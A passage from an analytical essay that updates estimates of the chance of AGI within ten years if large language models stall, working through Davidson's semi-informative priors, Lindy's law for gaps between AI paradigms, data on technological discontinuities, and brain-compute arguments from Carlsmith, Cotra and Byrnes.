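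For his overall estimate, he gives each of the three versions 30% of the initial weight and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He then shifts weight towards the assumptions under which the absence of AGI by 2020 is least surprising. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Deliberately pessimistic inputs give 1%, and deliberately optimistic ones give 18%.

How the weights shift is another argument against Laplace's rule. If you had started with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, and a first-trial probability of 1/10 if it is possible, you should have been 67% sure by 2020 that it is impossible. A project that easy would almost certainly have succeeded by then. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 20% would have risen only to 23%.

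### The figures at the start of 2027

The ten years from the start of 2027 run to the end of 2036, when Davidson's forecast also ends. In the central calendar-year version, the chance of AGI is 5/(300 + 71 + 4) = 5/375, or 1.3%, over the next five years and 10/(300 + 71 + 9) = 10/380, or 2.6%, over ten. (Davidson would count 70 failed years rather than 71, which hardly changes the results.) In the researcher-year version, if the field has kept growing at 11%, the past 71 years count as about 178 and the next ten as 25, so the ten-year chance is roughly 25/(300 + 178 + 25), or 5%.

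| Version | By end of 2036, as of end of 2020 | 2027–2031 | 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 20% | 6.5% | 12% |
| Calendar years, starting from 1/100 | 8.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Calendar years, starting from 1/300 | 4.2% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Calendar years, starting from 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Researcher-years, central case | 8% | 2.5% | 5% |

The estimate has fallen since 2020 mostly because six of the sixteen years have passed. The yearly chance in the central case has dropped only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 371.

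The estimate based on compute is harder to update, because its trials don't occur at a steady rate. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run was OpenAI's GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations). He expected the record to grow by between 3.3 and 6.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by 2036. The low figure assumes that somebody spends $100 million on a single run, and the high figure assumes $100 billion. Both assume that computing becomes a hundred times cheaper than in 2020.

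80,000 Hours estimates that total AI compute grows about threefold a year. If the largest training runs kept pace, they have already grown about 700-fold in six years, or 2.9 orders of magnitude. That would be nearly all of the growth in Davidson's low forecast and a little under half of that in his high one. This estimate is rough, because the largest run can grow faster or slower than the total. At fourfold a year, the largest runs would already have outgrown the low forecast.

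One of Davidson's compute calculations starts from the same 1/300 as before, which gives an even chance of AGI in the first 300 years of research. At typical research growth, 300 years amount to about 18 doublings of total research effort. He assumes that AI needs five doublings of compute to match one doubling of research, so an even chance of AGI takes about 91 doublings of compute, or 27 orders of magnitude. Compute had grown by about 18 orders of magnitude from one dollar's worth in 1956 to GPT-3. The chance of AGI during the next *g* orders of magnitude was therefore *g*/(27 + 18 + *g*), which is about 7% for the low forecast and 12% for the high one.

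If 2.9 of those orders of magnitude have passed without AGI and the forecasts for 2036 still hold, the low forecast leaves about a 1% chance of AGI and the high one about 7%. Davidson averaged this calculation with three others, whose benchmarks include the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. Adjusting all four in the same way lowers his estimate from 15% to about 6 or 7%.

If growth has simply come early, however, it would be odd to leave the forecasts for 2036 unchanged. Another ten years of threefold annual growth in compute would add 4.8 orders of magnitude and give about 9% in the calculation that starts from 1/300. If growth slows to 50% a year, as 80,000 Hours thinks it could once chip factories become the limit, ten years would add only 1.8 orders of magnitude and give about 3.5%. The failure itself has little effect, lowering the chance of success in the next order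 of magnitude from about 2.2% to 2.0%. The estimate depends mainly on how much compute is still to come, and a stall would make that less certain.

Davidson also calculated that his overall estimate of 8% would fall to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025. Another year without AGI lowers it to a little over 4% for the decade to the end of 2036, assuming the growth he forecast in 2021.

### Whether the method deserves any trust

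The harshest objection came from a reader commenting on the forum version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*. The reader denied that a first trial is clearly defined and has a sensible probability of success, let alone one that bears on the success of every later trial, and called the resulting prior "useless".

The objection is right that no one could have built AGI in 1956, so a model shouldn't make the first year of work the most likely to succeed. Davidson accepts this and tries a version in which AGI needs several independent parts, which gives the early years almost no chance of success. He adjusts the inputs to keep the probability of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. The chance by 2036 then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts, and to 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moves from the early years to later ones. He argues, without claiming to have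 proved it, that other reasonable curves would also change the estimate by no more than a factor of two.

So the fictional first trial is only a limited problem. The figure "1 in 300" is best read as an awkward way of writing "one chance in four within a century", and the argument should be about whether that chance is right. On that reading, though, the elaborate mathematics adds little to the result, which depends mostly on a judgement about how AGI compares with other ambitious projects.

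Three academic reviews accompany the report. Robin Hanson, an economist, opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. In Davidson's report, the assumption most worth examining is the choice of reference classes. Reviewers proposed several that he didn't work through. One consists of ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Another covers the time from the first idea of a machine to a working one, such as from Charles Babbage's designs to Alan Turing's computers, or from ancient Greek dreams of flight to the Wright brothers.

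Most of these would lower the estimate, some by a lot. The ancient ambitions are probably too pessimistic a comparison, because human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible and nothing comparable exists for teleportation. The gap between idea and machine is harder to dismiss. If we date the idea of a thinking machine to long before 1956, AGI looks like a project that has already taken centuries, though hardly anybody worked on it for most of that time.

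The method also leaves out what AI systems can already do. The person in isolation would make the same forecast whether the best program of 2026 played passable draughts or proved new theorems. Davidson left this out on purpose because he wanted a starting point to which one could add other evidence. The omission matters a great deal here, because a stall would be evidence about how far away AGI is. If LLMs came close to AGI and then stalled, that might mean that only one piece was missing, or that the missing piece was the hard part.

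Davidson calculates how such knowledge could change the estimate. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% as of 2020. If AGI still needed two independent discoveries, each as elusive as AGI itself had been, the chance would fall to 4% (20% of 20%), and with three it would fall below 1%. These figures are too low because they assume independence. If AGI had a thousand parts and researchers had finished 997 of them, that success would not raise the model's estimate for the remaining three. Still, the calculation shows how sharply the ten-year chance could fall if a stall exposed several unrelated gaps.

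### Turning it into a rate for the remaining routes

The prior covers every route to AGI, including LLMs. If LLMs have stalled, the estimate should exclude their share of the probability, but it isn't obvious how large that share is.

The case for keeping the central estimate at 2.6% if LLMs stall is stronger than the case for lowering it, because Davidson derived it from whole fields and not from particular methods. His reference classes already contain dead ends. A field that needed 75 years to reach its goal presumably spent some of them on methods that didn't work, and its record includes the time it took to recover. On this view, a stalled paradigm is an ordinary event in a difficult project. The alternative is to subtract the share of the estimate that depends on LLMs. If half of the chance in the coming decade would have come through them, the 2.6% becomes about 1.3%. A forecaster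 who had raised the estimate because LLMs looked promising would have to remove that increase in either case.

The researcher and compute versions need a larger correction. Much of the recent growth in both went into LLMs, and a larger LLM is hardly a trial of an unrelated method. An estimate for other routes should count only the effort that goes into other methods. Leaving most of that growth out of the past failures raises the estimate slightly, but leaving out future spending on LLMs lowers it much more. The 9% from another decade of threefold growth in the largest training runs applies only if those runs use something new.

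There is also a case for counting failed years from a later date. The main reply in the 2025 dispute was that compute has only recently become cheap enough for brain-scale experiments. Someone who accepts this could treat failures before 2000 as almost no evidence about brain-like methods, and might also choose a higher first-trial probability. With 27 failed years from 2000 to 2026 and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(100 + 27 + 9), or about 7%. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives almost 12%, but Davidson thinks a higher one would be hard to justify. With 1/300, the later start makes little difference and the chance is 3%.

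Davidson acknowledges a weakness in the framework: its near-term predictions are too high, because present systems are clearly not about to become AGI. The overestimate would be greater after a stall, because a replacement for LLMs would take time to develop. If that ruled out AGI in the first five years, the central calendar-year case would give a probability of 5/380, or again about 1.3%, for the whole decade.

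## Estimates from the gaps between past advances

AI researchers have made several large advances in the past seventy years, but the priors above are based only on their failure to build AGI in that time. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs one more such advance can estimate how soon to expect it. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI, and estimates a 25% chance that the next paradigm will appear within three to five years. He points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI think that will also take about three to five years.

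### Lindy's law

Alexander applies Lindy's law to the wait for the next big advance. The law is a rule of thumb for guessing how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* quotes a version in which the remaining life expectancy of a technology or an idea is proportional to its age.

Suppose you look at this wait at a random moment, when it has already lasted *a* years. You are equally likely to be at any point in it, whether 10% of the way through or 90%. For the wait to go on for at least another *t* years, you must be no more than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of the way through, and the chance of that is also *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance that the advance comes within *t* years is the remainder:

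$$P = \frac{t}{a+t}$$

This probability reaches one half when *t* equals *a*, and one quarter when *t* is a third of *a*. Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning. The median wait for another advance as large as the transformer is therefore nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, the median is sixteen years and the 25% point is a little over five.

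He doesn't give chances for five and ten years, but they follow from the same formula. For an advance the size of the transformer, the chance is 5/14 (36%) within five years and 10/19 (53%) within ten. For one the size of deep learning, it is 5/21 (24%) within five years and 10/26 (38%) within ten.

Davidson's central estimate for AGI in the next ten years was only 2.6%. The main reason for the difference is that Alexander's figures are for the next large advance, which could fall well short of AGI. They also start the clock at the last success and not in 1956. (Laplace's rule turns into the same formula as its trials get shorter, so Lindy's law applied to AGI itself since 1956 gives about the same 12% as before.)

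Under Lindy's law, the chance of an advance in the coming year falls as the wait grows, from 10% after nine years to 5% after nineteen. Several of Alexander's readers thought the chance should rise instead, because an advance would be increasingly overdue. One of them changed their mind after another reader compared the wait to hunting for a rare item in a video game. If you don't know how often the item appears, each failed attempt is evidence that it appears rarely. Buses run on a timetable, so if one comes every twenty minutes and you have waited seventeen, the next should arrive soon. Nobody has a timetable for new paradigms, so the video game seems the better comparison.

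However, one more year without a transformer-level advance lowers the ten-year chance of one only slightly, from 53% to 50%. *Any changes to your median timeline until AGI*, an earlier forecast, gave more weight to such a year, calling the lack of a transformer-level paradigm shift the most important update from deep learning over the preceding year.

### When the question comes up

Another reader applied the law to past advances. In 2007, forty years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of forty years for the next breakthrough, but deep learning arrived three years later. In 2011, it would have given a median wait of one year, but the transformer arrived six years later.

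These errors do balance out, as the law's defenders usually say, but only because of how the law works. Its median is too early in the first half of any gap and too late in the second, whatever the gap's length or the field. Someone who applies the law at a random moment will therefore be right on average.

People tend to write about AI paradigms soon after an advance, when AI is exciting, rather than at random moments, and the law is too optimistic in those years. This is a reason to lower Alexander's figures, though it's hard to say by how much.

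The conditional estimate also starts from the stall, which hasn't happened yet. If LLMs stalled in 2030 and no comparable advance had arrived by then, thirteen years would have passed since the transformer and twenty since deep learning. The chance of another advance within ten years would fall to 43% for one the size of the transformer and 33% for one the size of deep learning.

### Changing the list of advances

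The law's estimate depends only on the time since the last comparable advance, and so on which advances count as comparable. Alexander's list has two later entries, chat training and reasoning. His readers proposed earlier ones. One called the transformer a clever improvement on existing networks and not really a new paradigm, which would make deep learning the last new paradigm. Another linked the shift to deep learning to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that pioneered the use of graphics chips to train larger networks on more data. Several noted that backpropagation was missing. This method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error was reinvented several times before it became widely used in about 1986. One reader suspected that AGI might need analogue hardware, which would be a bigger change than digital computing was.

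| Last comparable advance | Years ago | Next one within 5 years | Next one within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (2024) | 2 | 71% | 83% |
| Chat training (2022) | 4 | 56% | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 36% | 53% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 14 | 26% | 42% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 24% | 38% |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 40 | 11% | 20% |
| Digital computing (1940s) | about 80 | 6% | 11% |

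The ten-year chance ranges from 11% to 83%, depending on the size of the advance needed. Most of this spread is legitimate, because small advances are more common than large ones. But a forecaster has to judge how big the missing advance is before applying the law, which doesn't provide an estimate of that size. One reader suspected that learning on the job might be a bigger shift than almost anything in the history of deep learning. If so, the lower rows apply.

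The list was made in hindsight, so it contains only the ancestors of today's chatbots. Another reader pointed out that it omits support vector machines and random forests, two other ways of learning from data that were popular for many years. Somebody drawing up the list in 2005 would surely have included them, and would have thought that advances came more often but led less directly towards AGI. The next advance may also have happened already, because people can take years to recognise one. The transformer was published five years before ChatGPT made it famous outside the field.

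A different complaint was that Alexander makes a statistical argument from a single data point. One can use more of them. Suppose that advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate, that every order of magnitude for this rate was equally plausible beforehand, and that *k* advances arrived in the last *T* years. The chance of at least one more in the next *t* years is then

$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{k}$$

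With one advance in nine years, this is the same as Lindy's law. Alexander's 53% is therefore the result of using only the last nine years. The seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop brought three advances that he might call comparable (the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer), which gives 19% for the next five years and 33% for the next ten. Counting chat training and reasoning as well raises these figures to 29% and 49%.

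A reader made a similar point about the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning, and thought that another advance of that size should take 40 to 50 years. Alexander told the reader who had applied the law to 2007 and 2011 that he would give more weight to recent breakthroughs, because the pace might have changed. That's fair, since AI was a much smaller field in 1980 and computers were far weaker. Counting from just after 2010 gives one transformer-sized advance in sixteen years, and a 38% chance of another within ten. Anything between 33% and 53% seems defensible for a transformer-sized advance.

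### From the next advance to AGI

None of these figures is a probability of AGI, because the next advance could easily fall short of AGI, as all six on Alexander's list did.

Suppose each new advance has a one-in-three chance of being enough for AGI. If only the next advance counted, the ten-year probabilities would fall by two-thirds, from 53% to 18% and from 38% to 13%. Counting later advances as well raises them to 27% and 17%.

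AGI might instead need exactly two more advances, one after the other. Lindy's law cannot handle this on its own, because the day after the first advance it would imply that the second was imminent. In the version with a constant but unknown rate, starting from a single past advance, the chance of two advances within a given period is the square of the chance of one, so a 53% chance of one means a 28% chance of two.

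| Basis for the rate | Period | At least one advance | A sufficient one, if one in three suffices | Two advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in the 9 years since the transformer | 5 years | 36% | 16% | 13% |
| | 10 years | 53% | 27% | 28% |
| One in the 16 years since deep learning | 5 years | 24% | 9% | 6% |
| | 10 years | 38% | 17% | 15% |
| Three in the 70 years since Dartmouth | 5 years | 19% | 7% | 2% |
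| | 10 years | 33% | 13% | 8% |

If a new method took five years to develop, the five-year figures would be the chances of AGI within ten years. With the one-in-three chance, the probability of AGI within ten years would be between 7% and 16%.

A one-in-three chance that the next advance is enough for AGI may be too high. Six advances have not produced AGI, so Laplace's rule would put the chance at one in eight, which would lower the 27% in the table to 12%. But the rule doesn't account for how much closer AI has come to AGI, and an advance that adds to systems like today's LLMs is more likely to produce it than the multi-layer perceptron was.

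*New Paradigms Won't Save You* mostly skips this step. Its conclusion holds for people who think AGI needs one more shift as big as the transformer or deep learning, and Alexander says explicitly that he is answering that view. But one of his readers pointed out that the argument fails if AGI is 20 to 100 paradigms away. On the most favourable row of the table, the chance of 20 new paradigms within ten years is about three in a million. Needing that many seems implausible, but needing even two would weaken the conclusion.

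### More researchers, harder problems

Alexander expects the next advance sooner than Lindy's law would suggest. The next paradigm may be harder to find because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, but he argues that fields usually gain researchers over time, which keeps the gaps between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI itself may soon help with the research.

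The best-known evidence on this comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) split growth into the number of researchers and the productivity of each, and found that the number was rising while productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Their main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a computer chip. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year.

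This fits Alexander's claim better than the title suggests. Chips did keep improving at a steady rate, because the industry kept hiring. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the paper, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone doesn't imply stagnation. However, with productivity falling by 6.8% a year, the number of researchers has to grow by about 7% a year, or double every ten years, to keep discoveries coming at the same pace.

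AI research has grown faster than that. Davidson put its growth at 11% a year. If AI ideas get harder to find as quickly as chip ideas did, the field's output has still grown by about 3.5% a year. At that rate, the nine years since the transformer produced less than eight years' worth of research at today's pace, and the next ten would produce almost twelve years' worth. This raises the ten-year chance of another advance comparable to the transformer from 53% to about 60%. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the next ten years would produce only about seven years' worth, and the chance would be a little under 50%.

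So Alexander is probably right about the direction of the correction while the field grows, but it is modest, and a stall could reverse it. The analogy with chip research, which is a long series of improvements along one path, is also loose, and nobody has measured whether new paradigms get harder to find at a similar rate. As with Davidson's figures, research on LLMs may contribute little to the search for a replacement.

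One reader rejected the premise that advances depend on time or headcount. This reader argued that neural networks made little progress for decades, then improved rapidly once there was enough compute and data to make them useful, so a forecaster should ask what a new method could exploit that LLMs cannot. If so, the large stock of chips left after a stall might matter more than the nine years. This account is appealing for deep learning but fits backpropagation less well. Another reader argued that people could have adopted backpropagation at least ten years earlier, and saw no sign that a lack of compute had held it back.

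### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

A much larger data set seems at first to contradict all of this. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. That is 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

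The study found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, raised the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at once. The average trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which comes to a 1% chance in ten years. For trends that had at least one such jump, the rate was 0.002 a year, or a 2% chance in ten years.

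Even this is probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and mostly investigated the promising ones, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound. It found a large, robust jump in 32% of its trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counted "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those met the stricter standard, a possibility the paper considers, the rate would be 8%. However, AI Impacts covered only a short period for some trends and could have missed jumps outside it, which would make its figure too low.

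The rarity of large jumps is hardly evidence that new AI paradigms are rare, so it doesn't justify putting the chance of one within ten years at about 1%. Even the arrival of deep learning barely shows up in these data. AlexNet is among the cases, and it was not a jump of even ten years' progress in the error rate of image recognition, though this comparison is weak because there were only two earlier years of competition results. The best chess programs made no such jump between 1984 and 2018 either.

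The data are more informative about what happens after a discovery. If LLMs stall far short of AGI, a new method would probably speed up progress rather than close the whole distance in one leap. Such a leap would be a large jump, and large jumps are rare even among technologies that people nominated as examples of them. After a new family of superconductors appeared in 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. In both cases, the gains still took years of work.

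## Estimates from the human brain

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence. A forecaster can estimate how much computation it does while a child grows up, use that as a rough guide to how much AGI needs, and work out when researchers could first afford that much. This calculation doesn't depend on LLMs. By some estimates the date was only a few years ago, which makes this the best argument for expecting AGI soon even if LLMs stall.

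### The argument from cheap compute

The main reply in the 2025 dispute estimates that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the reply projects that it will cost around $30,000 five years later. At that price, a small company can pay for dozens of experiments and a large one for thousands. So if AGI tends to arrive at about the time when people can afford many experiments at human scale, it should arrive around now.

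Cheap compute can bring a discovery closer, as it did with deep learning. Epoch AI points out that many of deep learning's successful algorithms were already decades old when compute became cheap enough for them to work well. A brain-like method could likewise exist today but need more compute than is affordable.

The forecaster also expected compute and research spending to keep growing by orders of magnitude, with some of the money going to things other than LLMs, but thought that reasons of this kind alone justify at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. LLMs raise that chance somewhat, partly because a new paradigm could build on them even if they were not enough. If LLM progress stalls, the forecaster put the chance at around 20%.

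That is almost eight times Davidson's central estimate of 2.6% for the coming decade. The forecaster didn't derive either percentage, so both are judgements about how strong the argument is.

### From operations per second to a lifetime

Lifetime compute is the brain's operations per second multiplied by the seconds it takes to grow up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the operations per second.

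*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares several ways of estimating the answer. Carlsmith gives most weight to estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does. A crude version of this estimate starts with the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each passes on a signal about once a second, and modelling one signal takes one to ten operations, the total is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

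Carlsmith finds it plausible that matching the brain's performance on tasks takes anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also looks at parts of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate, such as the visual cortex, and takes the results as weak evidence that this range isn't much too low. The brain's energy budget, combined with the physical limits on computing, suggests an upper bound. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

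| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | Cost in 2025 | Cost in 2030 | When the largest training runs got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | $7,000 | $1,000 | Before 2020 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $670,000 | $100,000 | Between 2020 and 2022 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $67 million | $10 million | About 2025 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | $670 billion | $100 billion | Not yet |

The costs use the prices from the 2025 dispute. The dates are based on a few known training runs (GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and Google's PaLM about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022). For 2025, they are based on training compute tripling every year since GPT-3.

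The figure of 3 × 10²³ FLOP is about a third of what Carlsmith's best guess implies, a small difference given that the range spans a factor of 10,000. A hobbyist could afford a lifetime of brain computation at the low end of the range, but only a rich company could at the high end, and it would hesitate to pay for a second. The argument requires many experiments, so it works well in the first two rows and badly in the third. If researchers need 10 to 100 full runs to get the settings right, as Byrnes has reportedly guessed, the search would cost $2–20 million at 3 × 10²³ FLOP a run and 2025 prices.

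Carlsmith estimates how much hardware would be enough given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". He doesn't discuss how hard. He also suspects that FLOP are often not the bottleneck in modelling brains. At one byte per synapse, a model of the brain would need 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming graphics card. A machine able to hold the model could therefore be expensive even if a lifetime's worth of arithmetic were cheap.

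### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in her biological anchors report of 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a standard about effects, so it doesn't match the definition of AGI exactly. Cotra considered six "anchors", each of which uses a biological quantity to estimate the training compute needed with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

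| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
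| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the one that matters for the argument from cheap compute, and Cotra gave it the least weight. Its median is far above the 10²⁴ FLOP that Carlsmith's best guess implies. She multiplied the brain's computation by about 1,000, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts and because deep learning needs so much data. She then shifted probability away from the low end, because the anchor would otherwise have implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would be transformative. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft,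 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2019 and was not transformative.

In the 2025 dispute, the forecaster said that most of the lifetime anchor's probability falls within the next ten years. That timing is about right. If the largest training runs now use around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they will reach 10²⁸ in about 2030 with threefold growth a year, or in about 2036 with growth of 50% a year. But 10²⁸ FLOP is about 30,000 times as much computation as $200,000 buys, and a single run of that size would cost about $1 billion even at the price forecast for 2030. If Cotra's correction is right, a few companies will soon be able to afford a lifetime run, but experiments at this scale will not be cheap.

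Byrnes rejects the correction. He argues that Carlsmith has already converted neurons and synapses into computer operations, so a further penalty for human inefficiency counts the same thing twice. His own estimate would be lower than Carlsmith's, because running an algorithm directly takes far less compute than simulating the hardware it evolved on. A laptop multiplies two numbers almost instantly, but it would take much longer to do so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He also argues that nobody could have trained a brain-like system in 2019, when AlphaStar was trained, without knowing the algorithm, however much compute they had.

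Byrnes seems right that a penalty derived from deep learning shouldn't apply to a method assumed to learn as efficiently as a brain. But early versions of a new method tend to be clumsy, which he allows for.

### What later assessments change

Cotra's full calculation gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander finds most of her assumptions surprisingly good. She roughly foresaw the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was wrong. She based it on a single study of image recognition and admitted it was the part she had researched least. In her model and a later one by Davidson, effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

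That date doesn't apply to a world in which LLMs have stalled, because the measured progress came from making deep learning, above all LLMs, more efficient. Those gains wouldn't speed up a brain-like method that nobody has found. Alexander reserves dates after the 2040s for people who expect the current paradigm to fail.

The weights would have to change too. The three neural network anchors together have 65%, and they describe roughly the approach that a technical ceiling would discredit. If a forecaster dropped them and rescaled the rest, the lifetime anchor's share would rise from 5% to 14%. If between half and all of its range became affordable in the coming decade, it would contribute 7 to 14 percentage points, assuming somebody also had the right algorithm. To get 20% from this anchor alone, a forecaster would have to give it a weight of at least 20%. Someone who rejects Cotra's correction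 could reasonably do that, but the resulting estimate would depart substantially from her report.

### One lifetime or all of evolution

The commenter on the other side of the 2025 dispute found the argument from cheap compute plausible but not compelling, and asked why a single lifetime was the right comparison. A newborn's brain already has its learning algorithm, which came from evolution. For researchers who don't have that algorithm, the work ahead may be more like evolving a brain than like the learning a child does.

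Cotra's estimate of the computation done by evolution assumes about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with a nervous system doing as much computation as a nematode's. At several thousand operations a second each, the total over 500 million years is around 10⁴¹ FLOP. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10⁴⁵, which is 10,000 times too high.) Critics have objected that evolution also needed an environment, and that simulating one could take far more computation than simulating neurons. At the extreme, a molecular simulation of the whole Earth would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

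The forecaster replied that both comparisons deserve some weight, but evolution deserves less because it was extremely inefficient. The commenter answered that evolution also had far more data than one lifetime provides. By the end they agreed to put some weight near each, and the commenter wasn't sure they still disagreed.

That compromise allows a rough calculation. Suppose AGI needs between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The largest training runs have already covered a little over two of these 17 orders of magnitude. If training compute keeps tripling every year for another ten years, it will cover 4.8 more, which gives about a one-in-three chance of reaching the required amount. With growth of 50% a year, the chance would be 12%. If the upper end were 10⁶⁰ FLOP, the chances would be 14% and 5%, respectively.

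So an estimate of 20% is not far-fetched. But this calculation assumes that AGI arrives as soon as somebody can afford it, provided the largest training runs use the new method. If there is only an even chance that someone has the right algorithm by then, the probabilities are halved, from a third to a sixth and from 12% to 6%.

### An algorithm waiting in the cortex

Byrnes has a more specific reason to think the algorithm is within reach. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns everything from experience, and that this algorithm accounts for most of human intelligence.

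Byrnes argues that the algorithm can't be too complicated, because the genome has to specify it. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, down to the hair follicles. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which LLMs lack. He expects training such a system to take around 2 × 10²² FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the LLMs of 2022, and expects little further work to be needed once the method does anything impressive.

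The human brain shows that a method unlike today's LLMs can produce general intelligence, but it is much less useful for predicting when people will build such a system. People could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before the Wright brothers flew a powered airplane in 1903.

The small size of the genome is also weaker evidence for a simple learning algorithm than it sounds. The genome limits how complex the algorithm can be, but an algorithm far below that limit could still be too complex for people to design. The genome holds roughly 750 megabytes, and if just 1% of that described the learning algorithm, it would amount to well over 100,000 lines of code, whereas the basic ideas behind an LLM fit on a few pages. Several of Byrnes's readers doubted that the brain would turn out to be simple, and one suspected that development adds parts of the algorithm that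 aren't in the genes.

### Whether neuroscience or deep learning should have found it

Byrnes accepts that neuroscience, despite its age, hasn't found this algorithm. He says there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and that the simulations based on them are toys. He replies that a simple idea can still take a very long time to find, and his example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unproven despite a $1 million prize. If the proof reported this autumn is correct, the example supports his claim that a very old problem can be solved suddenly, but it is weaker evidence for progress without LLMs, because an LLM helped to solve it.

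The slow progress of neuroscience should lower the estimate somewhat. A forecaster who expected the algorithm to be easy to find by studying the brain should have expected at least one theory to work in a useful program by now. The slow progress is weaker evidence against somebody finding the algorithm by experimenting with programs, since until recently few people could afford to run such experiments at the scale of a brain.

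Other critics think deep learning has already found much of what Byrnes is looking for. The cortex seems to build a model of the world by predicting what comes next, and a transformer does something similar. One reader cited the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that machine learning has worked out much of how the cortex works. The same reader noted that several rival architectures match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Another reader answered that these architectures might all share the limits of one general approach. A third thought that the main thing missing is an equivalent of the older parts of the brain beneath the cortex, and that AGI would look like an LLM with some extra parts.

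Byrnes's best evidence against this is how children learn language. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one. He doubts that an LLM trained without any language would do the same. A reader pointed to simulated agents that Mordatch and Abbeel built in 2017, which began without language and developed symbols with interpretable meanings. That result is impressive, but those symbols are much simpler than a grammar.

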